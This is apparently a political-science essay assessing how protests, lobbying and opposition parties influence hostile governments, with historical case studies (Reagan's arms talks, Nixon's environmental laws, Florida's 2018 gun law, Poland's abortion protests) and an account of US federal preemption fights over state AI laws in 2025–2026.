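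In Gause's theory, a representative already knows what protesters want but not how much they care. Protesting is harder for people with little money or organisation, so when they protest, the representative can infer that they care a great deal and may vote on the issue. The theory is more relevant to a hostile politician than models in which protesters supply facts, because a representative who is certain that AI is safe can still learn that constituents will vote against anyone who refuses to regulate it.

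Representatives were about 10 percentage points more likely to support liberal protesters' position if there had been a protest in their district, after adjusting for lasting differences between districts. The increase was 17 points when the protesters were mainly people of colour and 8 points when they were mainly white. For low-income protesters it was 44 points, but that estimate is imprecise and comes only from protests about disability rights and Latino rights.

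Gause sometimes matches protests to votes loosely. In 1992, riots and protests broke out in several cities after a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist. Gause matched many of these events to a bill that provided emergency aid after the destruction in Los Angeles and Chicago. A representative from Los Angeles had good reason to vote for that aid whether or not the protesters had persuaded anyone.

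The bigger problem for this question is that, according to Leuschner, the effect came mostly from Democrats, who already shared the protesters' preferences, and from women. Gause's study is therefore good evidence that protest can strengthen a sympathetic legislator's support, but weak evidence that it can win over an opponent.

Gause also looked at representatives' whole records on minority issues, using scores rescaled to run from 0 to 100. A liberal protest in the district was associated with a score 1.3 points more liberal, whereas Democrats scored 39 points more liberal than comparable Republicans. The shift is about 3% of the difference between the parties. For the Tea Party rallies, the equivalent figure was 4% to 5%. The two studies cover different decades, causes and methods, so their rough agreement lends some support to both estimates. A shift of that size could change an undecided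 representative's vote, but it would barely move a committed opponent.

### Calls and lobbying

Advocates contact legislators far more often than they march, and researchers can test the effect of contact under real conditions by randomly choosing which legislators receive it. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole did this in Michigan, where constituents phoned the chosen state legislators about a bill against school bullying. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

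Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer later ran four field experiments on lobbying in two state legislatures and found no effect. State legislatures usually have only one or two hundred members, so a single experiment can easily miss a real effect or exaggerate a small one. Bullying in schools is also an easier subject than frontier AI, because no powerful industry profits from it.

The mixed results suggest that AI groups should not assume their briefings work. They could test this at little expense. A group that plans to brief a hundred state legislators over a year could do so in random order, then compare the positions of those it had and had not briefed by the middle of the year. This would also show whether the briefings work on opponents or only on legislators who already sympathize with the group.

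Some legislators respond to people who cannot vote for them. David Broockman varied whether the citizens who contacted American legislators lived in their districts. Black legislators remained more likely to respond to Black citizens even when those citizens lived elsewhere. They seem to have helped people they identified with, even without an electoral reward. Similarly, Trump's supporters might influence him even though he no longer needs their votes, because he may still care what they think of him.

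### Whether protests lead to laws

*The public, the protester, and the bill* (Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters, 2020) examines whether protests affect legislation, using data on Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States from different periods between 1974 and 2011. It sorts each country's laws, protests and public concerns into 12 subjects, such as health or education. It then tests whether a subject made up a larger share of laws after it had made up a larger share of protests, or after more people had called it the country's most important problem.

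Protest had no detectable effect on its own, but public concern had a small, statistically clear effect. When the share of people naming a subject as the most important problem was ten percentage points higher, that subject's share of new laws grew by roughly 0.6 points more the following year.

Protest mattered in a few areas. It was followed by more laws on social welfare. On unemployment, education and housing, public concern led to more legislation if protests also increased. Bernardi and colleagues think these issues affect people's daily lives so directly that politicians fear they will decide the next election. The researchers found no such pattern for the environment.

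If AI follows the same pattern, protests about lost jobs or chatbots in schools are more likely to lead to laws than protests about a future loss of human control. This is an extrapolation, since the data end in 2011, or in 1995 for the United States. The pattern also supports Leicht's worry that a popular movement could produce laws that do nothing about catastrophic risk.

The study also counted laws by subject, regardless of what they did. If it had covered AI, it would have counted a federal law cancelling every state's AI rules as a response to protest, just like a law requiring safety tests. A hostile government can pay a lot of attention to an issue and still pass laws that the people who raised it oppose.

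### How much distance costs

The Swedish results suggest that political distance greatly reduces politicians' willingness to promote a demand but only slightly reduces their willingness to hear it. Neither disappears, and even for protesters from the other side, the average politician was near the middle of the scale. This fits the laboratory experiments on protest as evidence.

An AI campaigner facing the Trump administration should expect less than the Swedish averages. Swedish municipalities run schools, and local politicians there are more used to dealing with residents directly than most. The imaginary protesters wanted a share of an existing budget, which a council can grant in part. Respondents also knew they were expected to answer constituents, so some probably overstated their openness. Researchers who studied how American legislators voted found small changes, mostly among those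 who were already sympathetic.

National politicians might be more responsive than councillors because a national campaign can threaten many of them at once. But that threat depends on a politician's risk of losing an election, and Trump faces no such risk himself. Republicans in Congress differ a lot in how much they disagree with campaigners and how easily they could lose their seats, so the most promising are those who are undecided about AI and hold competitive seats. Campaigners who have to choose should focus on those members before the White House.

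### Opposition parties

Opposition parties may take up a demand that the government will not. In *Who Responds?* (2014), Klüver and Spoon found that governing parties adjust their election programmes to voters' priorities less than other parties do. A governing party has to defend its record, while an opposition party can take up a new complaint without having to act on it immediately.

Hutter and Vliegenthart (2018), in *Who responds to protest?*, tracked which issues appeared in street protests and then in parliament in France, Spain, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Parties were more likely to respond to protests in the news if they were in opposition, and if their competitors had already reacted to the issue. They also tested whether a party's left-right position or radicalism made a difference, but their summary of the results singles out opposition and competition. Whether a party is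 in power may therefore matter at least as much as its ideology in determining whether it raises an issue in the first place.

Changing an election programme is a stronger commitment than raising an issue in parliament. In *Protest and Opposition Parties’ Election Strategies*, Böhmelt and Ezrow (2026) used the programmes of 153 opposition parties in 24 European democracies between 2000 and 2015 to test whether these parties moved away from the government on the left-right scale after protests against its economic policies. They give the example of France, where opposition parties took positions further from President Emmanuel Macron's after the Yellow Vest protests of 2018.

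Böhmelt and Ezrow estimate that for every ten such protests before an election, opposition parties' distance from the governing parties rose by 7.8%. But their measure squares the change in distance since the last election, so a gap that grows from 1.0 to 1.6 gets the same score as one that shrinks from 1.6 to 1.0. The main result shows that opposition parties reposition themselves more after protests, but is less informative about whether they move towards the governing parties or away from them. In a supplementary analysis, they found that party systems became more polarised, which supports their interpretation. The effect was weaker in some other versions of the analysis, including one restricted to large protests.

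A party can also move away from the government without adopting what the protesters want. For example, it could respond to protests about pensions by moving left on taxes. Nuclear energy is a more specific case and closer to AI, since both are technologies that many governments value and many citizens fear. Bischof (2016) collected statements about nuclear energy by 67 parties in 12 Western democracies. As anti-nuclear protest grew, left-wing parties saw a chance to move policy in the direction they already favoured, while right-wing parties saw a threat to their own position. Bischof also argues that protest succeeds only with support from the wider public.

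These findings suggest that AI campaigners could also work through an opposition party. The party can question officials about a demand, promise to enact it if elected, and turn it into a bill, as Sanders and Casar did with their superintelligence bill. But if Democrats make AI rules part of their case against Trump, Republicans may react as right-wing parties did to anti-nuclear protest. A campaign that wants votes from both parties would then lose potential Republican allies, even though it had gained a sponsor.

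This is less certain because parties in the four European countries paid more attention to a protest issue once their rivals had done so. A Republican in a close race might likewise not want to leave a popular issue to the Democrats. But paying attention to AI could mean offering a weaker alternative or attacking the Democrats' bill.

American campaigners have an advantage that most of the European ones lacked. In a parliamentary system, the opposition can usually ask questions but not decide what the legislature votes on. In the United States, a president's opponents can control Congress, which lets them hold hearings and schedule votes on AI bills. They can also block bills they dislike, which makes them especially useful to groups like EPIC that want to protect state laws. Groups that want new federal rules gain less, because Trump could still veto the bills.

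## When hostile governments have given way

A shift of a few points in a legislator's voting record won't get a treaty or a major law past a president who opposes it. Some hostile governments have nonetheless made large concessions after public campaigns. Four well-known cases are the American nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, the environmental laws of Richard Nixon's presidency, Florida's 2018 gun law and Poland's abortion protests. These cases are well known because something changed, so judging from them would overstate how often campaigns succeed. They are more useful for examining what each government had at stake when it gave way and how much it conceded.

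### The nuclear freeze campaign

Of the four campaigns, the freeze campaign is the most like AI advocacy. Its members feared a technology that could destroy civilisation, while President Ronald Reagan thought it more dangerous to fall behind a rival power. Reagan took office in January 1981 planning a large nuclear build-up, which he wanted to complete before holding arms talks with the Soviet Union. He filled his national security posts with opponents of arms control. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts 32 members of one hawkish pressure group in the administration by November 1981, including Reagan.

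Peace groups had been asking the United States to stop making nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, persuaded them to ask both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying the weapons. She expected most Americans to support a joint halt. AI campaigners who ask for a joint halt with China, rather than one by the United States alone, follow the same reasoning.

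The organisers worked hard to look respectable. They put their headquarters in St. Louis, far from the peace groups of the East Coast, and planned to win over peace organisations, then large interest groups, then the general public, before taking the issue into elections. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, describes how far they got:

- By mid-1982 the campaign was active in three-quarters of congressional districts.
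- On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York.
- That autumn voters in nine of ten states approved non-binding freeze proposals. More than 18 million people voted on them, 60% in favour, according to the University of Notre Dame.
- In five polls during 1983, an average of 72% of Americans supported a freeze and 20% opposed it.

The White House took the campaign seriously enough to fight it. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, led a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies, and told them and their deputies to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days. Reagan said that foreign agents had helped start the movement, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it.

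The freeze itself failed. The House of Representatives passed a resolution for it in 1983, but the Republican Senate defeated a similar one. The Democrats put it in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won re-election easily. He never negotiated a freeze, and American missiles began arriving in Western Europe in late 1983. Most Americans told pollsters they wanted a freeze, but evidently too few of them based their votes on it.

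Arms talks are a separate matter, and there Reagan's position did change:

- November 1981: he proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own.
- April 1982: he began saying publicly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".
- May 1982: the administration moved to open talks on long-range weapons.
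- January 1984: he gave a conciliatory speech about the two countries' common interest in avoiding war.
- December 1987: he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished the medium-range missiles.

### Why Reagan negotiated

Wittner credits the movement, and his best evidence is about people whose cooperation Reagan needed. Congress funded only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration wanted, and senators expected serious arms talks in return for those. McFarlane recalled that the administration could not get the money without an arms control policy "worthy of the name". European governments had agreed to host the new missiles, but they faced huge demonstrations at home and pressed Washington to negotiate seriously.

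The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf makes a narrower claim. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, a paper looking back on his research, Knopf (2018) concludes that the freeze campaign got the administration to the table earlier than it had intended and made it hurry to prepare its own proposals. Once serious bargaining began, protesters had little influence over the terms. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998), his earlier statistical analysis of the whole Cold War, found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek talks on long-range weapons.

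Both scholars' evidence has limits. Knopf took part in the freeze movement as a student. Wittner relies partly on interviews that officials gave in 1999, when they knew events had turned out well and had some reason to remember themselves as responsive.

Other historians give most of the credit to Reagan. Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* that he changed his mind in the ten weeks between the end of October 1983 and his speech the following January. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan*, a review of her book, lists the events she thinks changed it. The Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner. Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and received a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war. Soviet forces then went on alert during a NATO exercise. Fischer rejects two other explanations, that he was just preparing for an election year and that his advisers had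 taken control of policy. The reviewer doubts that Reagan changed his mind at all, and thinks he had always meant to build up American strength first and negotiate afterwards.

Leffler (2018), in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, thinks Gorbachev did more than Reagan to end the Cold War. He thinks Reagan contributed mainly through a sincere wish to abolish nuclear weapons, which helped him win Gorbachev's trust. Griffith (2025), reviewing Stephanie Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade*, objects that historians who credit activists overlook how completely the Reagan administration rejected their programme. The administration put hundreds of missiles into Europe against the activists' wishes, then gave them up in exchange for the Soviet Union giving up its own.

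The dates help to choose between these accounts. Reagan proposed talks in 1981 and 1982, before the events of autumn 1983 and before Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, so neither can explain the proposals. But the proposals produced no agreement, and the treaty of 1987 is hard to imagine without Gorbachev. Fischer's explanation also overlaps with Wittner's, since anti-nuclear campaigning helped create the audience for *The Day After*. Peterson (2018), in a review of William Knoblauch's *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War*, notes that White House staff feared the film would turn the public against the arms race. Knopf's claim fits the record best. The movement brought the talks forward, while Reagan's own views and a willing Soviet leader contributed more to the treaty.

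Some officials later said that the administration had designed the zero option for the Soviet Union to refuse, so that deployment could go ahead while the public calmed down. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, had worried that Moscow might accept. In February 1987 Gorbachev offered to settle the medium-range missiles separately from other disputes, and George Shultz, the secretary of state, judged that abandoning a position the United States had defended for years would be "political dynamite". AI campaigners could therefore benefit from an offer they think is insincere if, unlike a vague promise to develop AI responsibly, it is specific enough that withdrawing it would be embarrassing.

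Reagan's views were also closer to the protesters' than they appeared. In *A Conversation with Dr. Stephanie Freeman* (Johnson, 2024), Freeman calls him a nuclear abolitionist who disagreed with activists about how to eliminate nuclear weapons. Reagan met Helen Caldicott, a leading campaigner, at the White House in December 1982 and later mentioned her in National Security Council meetings. Freeman considers this situation unusual and believes that activists need allies in government. Trump has called warnings of an AI catastrophe a hoax, so campaigners cannot assume that he shares their aim.

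Reagan's need to win re-election explains part of his behaviour in his first term. Richard Wirthlin, who drafted his re-election plan, saw public fear of nuclear war as "a huge vulnerability". But Reagan signed the treaty in his second term, when he could not run again. By then the pressure came through Congress, which Shultz warned would not fund major weapons without meaningful talks. Trump needs Congress's money less for AI, because private companies fund most of its development, but he would need Congress to pass a federal law overriding state AI laws.

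### Environmental law under Nixon

Nixon had no strong views on pollution. One collection of his 1968 campaign material gave the environment, natural resources and energy 5 of its 174 pages, and his staff could not remember anyone asking him a question about the subject. Yet in 1970 he signed the National Environmental Policy Act, created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and signed the Clean Air Act, which required carmakers to cut emissions from new cars by 90% within five years.

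Public concern had risen very quickly. Layzer and Rinfret (2019), in *The Nation Tackles Air and Water Pollution*, reproduce polls that show how opinion differed from salience. The share of Americans who thought air pollution in their area was a serious problem rose fairly steadily, from 28% in 1965 to 69% in 1970. But only 1% mentioned pollution in May 1969 when asked for the country's most important domestic problems, compared with 25% two years later. Between those two polls, Cleveland's heavily polluted Cuyahoga River caught fire, and 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day, as estimated by *Time* magazine.

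Nixon called for new environmental regulation in his State of the Union address in January 1970 and sent Congress a 37-point programme in February. The first Earth Day was in April, so it cannot have caused these first moves. The historian J. Brooks Flippen said in BackStory's *Environmentalist or Pragmatist?* that Nixon saw a chance to win votes, especially among young people who opposed his war in Vietnam. He also wanted to get ahead of Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator known for his work on pollution and the likely challenger in 1972.

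The two men then tried to outdo each other. Nixon's air pollution bill went further than existing law, and a slightly stronger version passed the House by 374 votes to 1. In May a group led by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader published a report attacking Muskie as weak on air pollution. Muskie, who had previously left most of the job to the states, produced a bill much stricter than Nixon's. It passed the Senate by 73 votes to none, and the final law mostly followed it. Nader's group thus got a stricter law by criticising Muskie, who was already sympathetic, because he was competing with Nixon.

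Political competition is therefore the main alternative to the view that the movement won these laws, although politicians would have had little reason to compete on the issue without public concern. The EPA is partly a separate case, because the idea for it came from a commission that Nixon had asked to streamline the federal bureaucracy. The commission's staff included several people who wanted stronger environmental protection.

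Layzer and Rinfret also say the laws were easier to pass because business had not yet organised to lobby against them. AI companies and their investors already have, as Trump's advisers and allies showed when they stopped him from signing the testing order in May 2026. Politicians who competed to offer stronger AI rules would therefore take a greater political risk.

By 1972 Nixon thought Congress was going too far. Its water pollution bill would cost $18 billion, three times his own proposal, according to Layzer and Rinfret, and it set a goal of ending all discharges into the nation's waters by 1985. He vetoed it on 17 October, shortly before the election, arguing in *Veto of the Federal Water Pollution Control Act Amendments of 1972* (Nixon, 1972) that working people would eventually have to pay for it. Less than two hours later the Senate voted 52 to 12 to override him. The House followed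 the next day by 247 to 23, and the bill became law as the Clean Water Act.

Many in Nixon's own party voted to override his veto. According to the environmental lawyer Daniel Estrin, 96 House Republicans voted to override, and his figures imply that only 13 voted to sustain the veto. Waterkeeper's *The Bipartisan Beginnings of the Clean Water Act* records another 17 Republican votes to override in the Senate. Even William Ruckelshaus, whom Nixon had chosen to run the EPA, had urged him to sign the bill.

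Expecting the same for AI would be risky. Much of the money in the water bill was for sewage plants, which members of Congress could point to in their own districts, while rules on frontier AI would bring nothing so visible. More than a third of each chamber did not vote, which may have made it easier to reach the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto. Nixon also won 49 states three weeks later, so voters did not punish him for the veto.

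Even after the override, Nixon refused to spend about half the money, and the Supreme Court ruled against him only in 1975, as HuffPost recounts. He had already begun to lose interest in the environment, which Flippen attributes partly to frustration that Muskie kept proposing stronger measures than his and taking the credit. Nixon also came to believe that people would say they cared about pollution but vote on other issues, which left him little reason to stay with a cause he had adopted for votes.

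### Florida's gun law

On 14 February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. Republicans controlled the state's legislature and had worked closely with the National Rifle Association (NRA) for two decades to loosen gun laws. The NRA had also long supported Governor Rick Scott, a Republican, but he signed new gun restrictions 23 days after the shooting.

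Surviving students began a campaign online within days of the shooting and travelled to the state capitol on 20 February. Relatives of all 17 victims wrote to legislators supporting the bill, Education Week (2018) reported. The law raised the minimum age for buying any gun to 21 and imposed a three-day wait. It also banned bump stocks, which make a rifle fire faster, and let police ask a judge to remove guns from dangerous people, according to WGCU's *While Parkland Parents Watch, Gov. Scott Signs Florida's Landmark Gun Legislation* (2018).

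The students did not get the ban on assault weapons that many of them wanted. Republicans had blocked it in the first week, as Miami New Times reported in *Here Are the Florida Republicans Who Just Blocked Bans on Assault Weapons*. The law also included a voluntary programme to arm school staff. Richard Corcoran, the Republican Speaker, called the package one of the greatest victories gun owners had ever had. Marion Hammer, the NRA's chief lobbyist in the state, ridiculed that claim in *We Were Born at Night But It Wasn't Last Night, Mr. Speaker* (2018).

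Most of the votes for the law came from Republicans. The Senate passed it 20 to 18, and NRA-ILA (2018), the NRA's lobbying arm, named the 17 Republicans who voted for it and told its members to remember them. The House passed it 67 to 50. Hammer counted 19 Republicans among the opponents, so the other 31 must have been Democrats, many of whom objected to arming school staff. Supporters of AI rules might also have to choose between rejecting a mixed bill and accepting provisions they dislike to win Republican votes.

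Another possible explanation is that the killings moved legislators and the students made little difference. Florida passed no comparable law after a gunman killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016, when there was no such student movement. But this is only weak evidence that the students mattered, because the timing also differed. The Miami Herald points out that the legislature had gone home three months before Pulse, whereas it was in the middle of its annual session when the Parkland shooting happened. Republican legislatures have usually responded to mass shootings by loosening gun laws, so the Parkland shooting alone probably doesn't explain why this one tightened them.

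Washington is a better comparison because the same students pressured two Republican governments at once. Goldhaber, in *Gun control*, observes that Trump promised even bolder action than Florida's and then failed to deliver it, although his administration later banned bump stocks by regulation. Florida's legislators faced the victims' families and an end-of-session deadline. Scott was also about to run for the US Senate, a race he won that November by about 10,000 votes, while Trump would not face voters again for more than two years.

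Opponents have attacked the law ever since. In January 2026 the Florida House voted to lower the minimum age for buying rifles back to 18. It had done the same in each of the three previous years, and each time the Senate had declined to act (CBS News, *Florida House backs bill lowering buying age for rifles, long-guns*). Courts upheld the age limit, but the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, refuses to defend it (Perry 2026, *Uthmeier embraces DOJ opinion finding federal handgun sales ban unconstitutional*). In June 2026 he also agreed to settle an NRA lawsuit by conceding that the three-day wait is unconstitutional (The Western Journal 2026, *NRA Scores Huge Second Amendment Victory After State AG Agrees to Settle*). State AI laws have the same weakness, because a company or the federal government can challenge one in court and a later attorney general may decline to defend it.

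### Poland's abortion protests

Poland allows a comparison that the American cases do not, because much the same movement confronted the same governing party twice over abortion. Law and Justice, a conservative nationalist party, won a parliamentary majority in 2015. At the time, Polish law allowed abortion only if the pregnancy threatened the woman's life or health, if it resulted from a crime, or if the foetus had a severe defect.

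In September 2016 Poland's parliament sent to committee a citizens' bill that would have banned abortion except to save the woman's life and punished women who had abortions with up to five years in prison. On 3 October about 100,000 people, many of them women staying away from work and dressed in black, protested in towns across the country. Three days later parliament rejected the bill by 352 votes to 58, with most members of the governing Law and Justice party voting against it.

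The speed of the retreat suggests the protests mattered, and a deputy prime minister said they had taught the government humility. But the party could retreat easily because an anti-abortion group, not the government, had written the bill, and because the Catholic bishops, whose support the party valued, opposed jailing women. The party's leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, said soon afterwards that he still wanted to restrict abortions in cases of foetal defects.

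Four years later he got what he wanted when the Constitutional Tribunal, most of whose judges Law and Justice had chosen, ruled on 22 October 2020 that abortion for foetal defects was unconstitutional. This removed the grounds for nearly all of the country's legal abortions. The protests that followed were much larger, and police estimated that 430,000 people took part in a single day. The government delayed publishing the ruling for about three months, but it took effect when it was published in January 2021.

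The difference in outcomes is hard to attribute to elections, because both times the next parliamentary vote was about three years away. But the protesters were fighting a different kind of decision in 2020. In 2016 they needed parliament to vote down a bill, whereas reversing the 2020 ruling would have required new action by institutions that Law and Justice controlled. The pandemic may also have reduced the movement's influence, since the government could call the gatherings illegal and a threat to public health.

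Trump made a comparable move with his December 2025 order against state AI laws, after Congress had declined to override them. American courts are more independent than Poland's tribunal was, so groups like EPIC have an opportunity in court that the Polish protesters lacked.

Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023, when turnout reached 74%, the highest in any parliamentary election since the end of communism. Turnout rose especially sharply among voters under thirty. The result lends some support to the view that movements win through voters, but people were also angry about inflation and the government's conflicts with judges and the European Union. The three-year gap between the protests and the election makes it even harder to tell how many votes the protests changed.

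Changing the government did not restore the old law. The new prime minister, Donald Tusk, led a coalition that included social conservatives. In July 2024 parliament voted 218 to 215 against a bill to stop prosecuting people who help with abortions, and the next month Tusk admitted that he did not have a majority to legalise abortion. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, could also have vetoed any such law. American campaigners who helped Democrats win Congress in 2026 also face a hostile president and allies who may not agree on a bill.

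### What the cases have in common

The table compares the conditions in each case. Poland has two rows because the outcomes differed.

| Case | Ideological distance | Electoral exposure | Split in the governing coalition | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan, 1981–87 | Wide on the freeze, narrower on the final aim | High until 1984, low afterwards | Yes, over weapons funding and arms talks | Create a treaty and stop new weapons | No freeze, but earlier talks and eventually a different treaty |
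| Nixon, 1970–72 | Moderate, since he was mostly indifferent | High, with Muskie as a likely rival | Yes, clearly visible in the 1972 override | Create laws | Strong laws, one of them over his veto |
| Florida, 2018 | Wide | High, with elections that November | Yes, among Republican legislators | Create a law | Some restrictions, but no assault weapons ban |
| Poland, 2016 | Wide, though leaders had doubts about the bill | Moderate, with three years to go | Yes, over punishing women | Stop a bill | Bill dropped |
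| Poland, 2020 | Wide | Moderate, with three years to go | Some, but not enough to change the law | Reverse a court ruling | Ruling stood |

The table's five rows are too few to show which condition mattered most, and someone else might fill in several cells differently. The pattern broadly fits political mediation theory, which holds that tactics work only in a suitable political setting. Whenever a government gave way, some of its own supporters wanted it to, and they held votes or money it needed. Large crowds were not enough, since the biggest Polish protests achieved the least.

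Three of the four governments accepted something new, but the cases still seem to fit the rule that blocking is easier than creating. Reagan and the Florida legislature gave campaigners much less than they had asked for, and Nixon accepted strong air pollution rules when business was poorly organised. The 2016 Polish protesters, the only group that just wanted to stop a bill, won exactly what they demanded.

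Trump disputes that catastrophic AI risk is real, and he cannot run again. None of these leaders both dismissed the problem that campaigners raised and was free from reelection. Reagan feared nuclear war, and Nixon had no objection in principle to clean air. Scott opposed gun control but accepted that he had to respond to the shooting. The closest match is Reagan after 1984, when he could not run again either, but he still needed Congress to fund his weapons.

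### Campaigns that failed

The protests against the invasion of Iraq show that famous successes can mislead readers about how often protest works. On 15 February 2003, millions of people marched in hundreds of cities, in one of the largest coordinated protests in history. President George W. Bush said that setting policy by the size of a protest would be like governing by focus group. The invasion began less than five weeks later, and Bush won re-election the following year.

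Congress had authorised Bush to go to war in October 2002, so the marchers had no vote left to influence in Washington. In Britain, 139 members of Tony Blair's own party rebelled in parliament, but the opposition Conservatives supported the war and he won the vote comfortably. A split in the governing party therefore helps campaigners only if enough members rebel to change the result. Enough did in Turkey, where the government asked parliament on 1 March 2003 to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory, and the motion fell a few votes short.

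Adhikari argues in *The 'Megaphone Paradox'* that successful protests find an "institutional hinge", such as a powerful ally, a vulnerable coalition, or a court or legislature ready to act. His main example of failure is Iran in 2022, where huge protests followed the death of Mahsa Amini in custody. The protesters had no parliamentary bloc able to act and no visible split in the security forces to exploit, and the state killed hundreds of people.

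The idea is easy to apply in hindsight, because almost any success involved a helpful institution. It is more useful if campaigners name, before they start, the person or body whose cooperation the government needs. For a statute overriding state AI laws, that means the members of Congress whose votes Trump needs. It is harder to name anyone for binding federal rules, since supporters would need either Trump's signature or enough Republicans to override his veto.

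## AI rules in Congress and the states since 2025

Republicans in Congress first tried to override state AI laws in May 2025, but by December 2026 Trump still did not have the votes to do it. During that time several states adopted rules for frontier AI, while Congress adopted none. Two ideas from political science help explain this. Existing policy is easier to defend than to change, and people who make no progress at one level of government often take their demands to another, a practice called venue shopping.

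### How large the advantage of existing policy is

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) chose the lobbying issues in *Lobbying and Policy Change* at random to avoid relying on famous cases. They drew organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the most recent issue to reach them. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to payments for social workers who treat nursing home patients.

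They then followed each issue for about four years. Policy was unchanged on almost seven in ten issues after two years and on six in ten after four. When policy changed, the change was more often large than small.

Money mattered less than expected, mainly because rich organisations tended to face other rich organisations. One side had far more resources than the other on only 19 issues. The better-funded side sought to change existing policy on 12 of these and won some change on 5. It defended existing policy on the other 7 and lost on 1. In 16 disputes, businesses alone faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, and won 9.

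The president's position made a much larger difference.

| Administration's position | Issues | Large change within two years | Large change within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing for change | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Defending existing policy | 18 | 1 | 3 |

The Trump administration is trying to preempt state AI laws, while its opponents defend the existing policy of letting states write their own. Campaigners also want binding federal rules, and there they are the ones seeking change and the administration is defending existing policy. If AI were typical of these issues, Trump would have a slightly better than even chance of overriding state laws within two years, and campaigners would have about a one in eighteen chance of getting a major federal law past him. Their chances would improve if they waited, but one of the three later changes in the table happened because a new president reversed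 his predecessor's position.

These odds are rough because they rest on thirty issues from a quarter of a century ago. Presidents may also pick fights they expect to win, which would exaggerate their influence. AI is far more prominent than most of those issues, but that may not matter much, since Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no relationship between an issue's prominence and whether policy changed.

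### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into their budget bill. The Senate's budget rules allowed the bill to pass with a simple majority, so Republicans did not need Democratic votes there. But they held only 53 of the 100 seats, so four defections would defeat the ban if Democrats stayed united.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban, as did 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, a former Trump press secretary. They did not want Congress to take away their states' powers. Child-safety groups feared the ban would undermine laws on chatbots and sexual images. AI safety groups, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, also lobbied against it.

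Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the most important senator. She briefly agreed to a five-year version of the ban on state AI laws, with exemptions for child safety, then withdrew her support. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025) connects the ban's removal to her withdrawal and quotes her as saying that until Congress passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens."

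The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin greatly overstates the opposition to the ban. Even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed it, voted for removal after the compromise with Blackburn collapsed and he could no longer win.

AI safety groups can claim only part of the credit, because the most influential members of the coalition they joined had other reasons to be there. Blackburn had been working on children's online safety for years, and the governors had an interest in state power regardless of their views on AI. Without that coalition, the safety groups probably would not have won over the four Republicans they needed.

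Republican leaders tried again in November, when Representative Steve Scalise said they were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill. That bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could stop it on their own, and Senator Brian Schatz promised that they would. Congress left preemption out of the final bill.

### Attempts to override states without Congress

After failing twice in Congress, the administration also turned to other venues. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered a problem, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money left over from a federal broadband programme after building networks.

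A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so these measures could work only by persuading courts or deterring states. The White House said it would leave alone laws against fraud and laws protecting consumers or children, the subjects over which it had lost senators' votes.

The threats had little visible effect on the number of bills. In ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy group, says that legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. The June report found no indication that the administration had gone to court against a state or withheld money, but it overlooked Colorado, where the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes.

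On 20 March 2026 the White House went back to Congress with a legislative framework. It asked Congress to replace state rules with a "minimally burdensome national standard" and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. EPIC rejected the framework the same day, while Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), welcomed it.

On 1 July the FTC also voted to seek comment on a draft policy statement about implied preemption, the doctrine that federal law can displace a conflicting state law without mentioning it. According to Broadband Breakfast, a law like Colorado's would be void under the draft wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement only announces how an agency interprets the law, so a judge would still have to agree. By the end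 of November the FTC had not adopted the statement, and no court had ruled on the theory.

### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to combine preemption with federal safety rules. In June 2026 they released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but not how people use them.

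In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. The plans would have had to cover models that evade human oversight. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could have enforced the rules.

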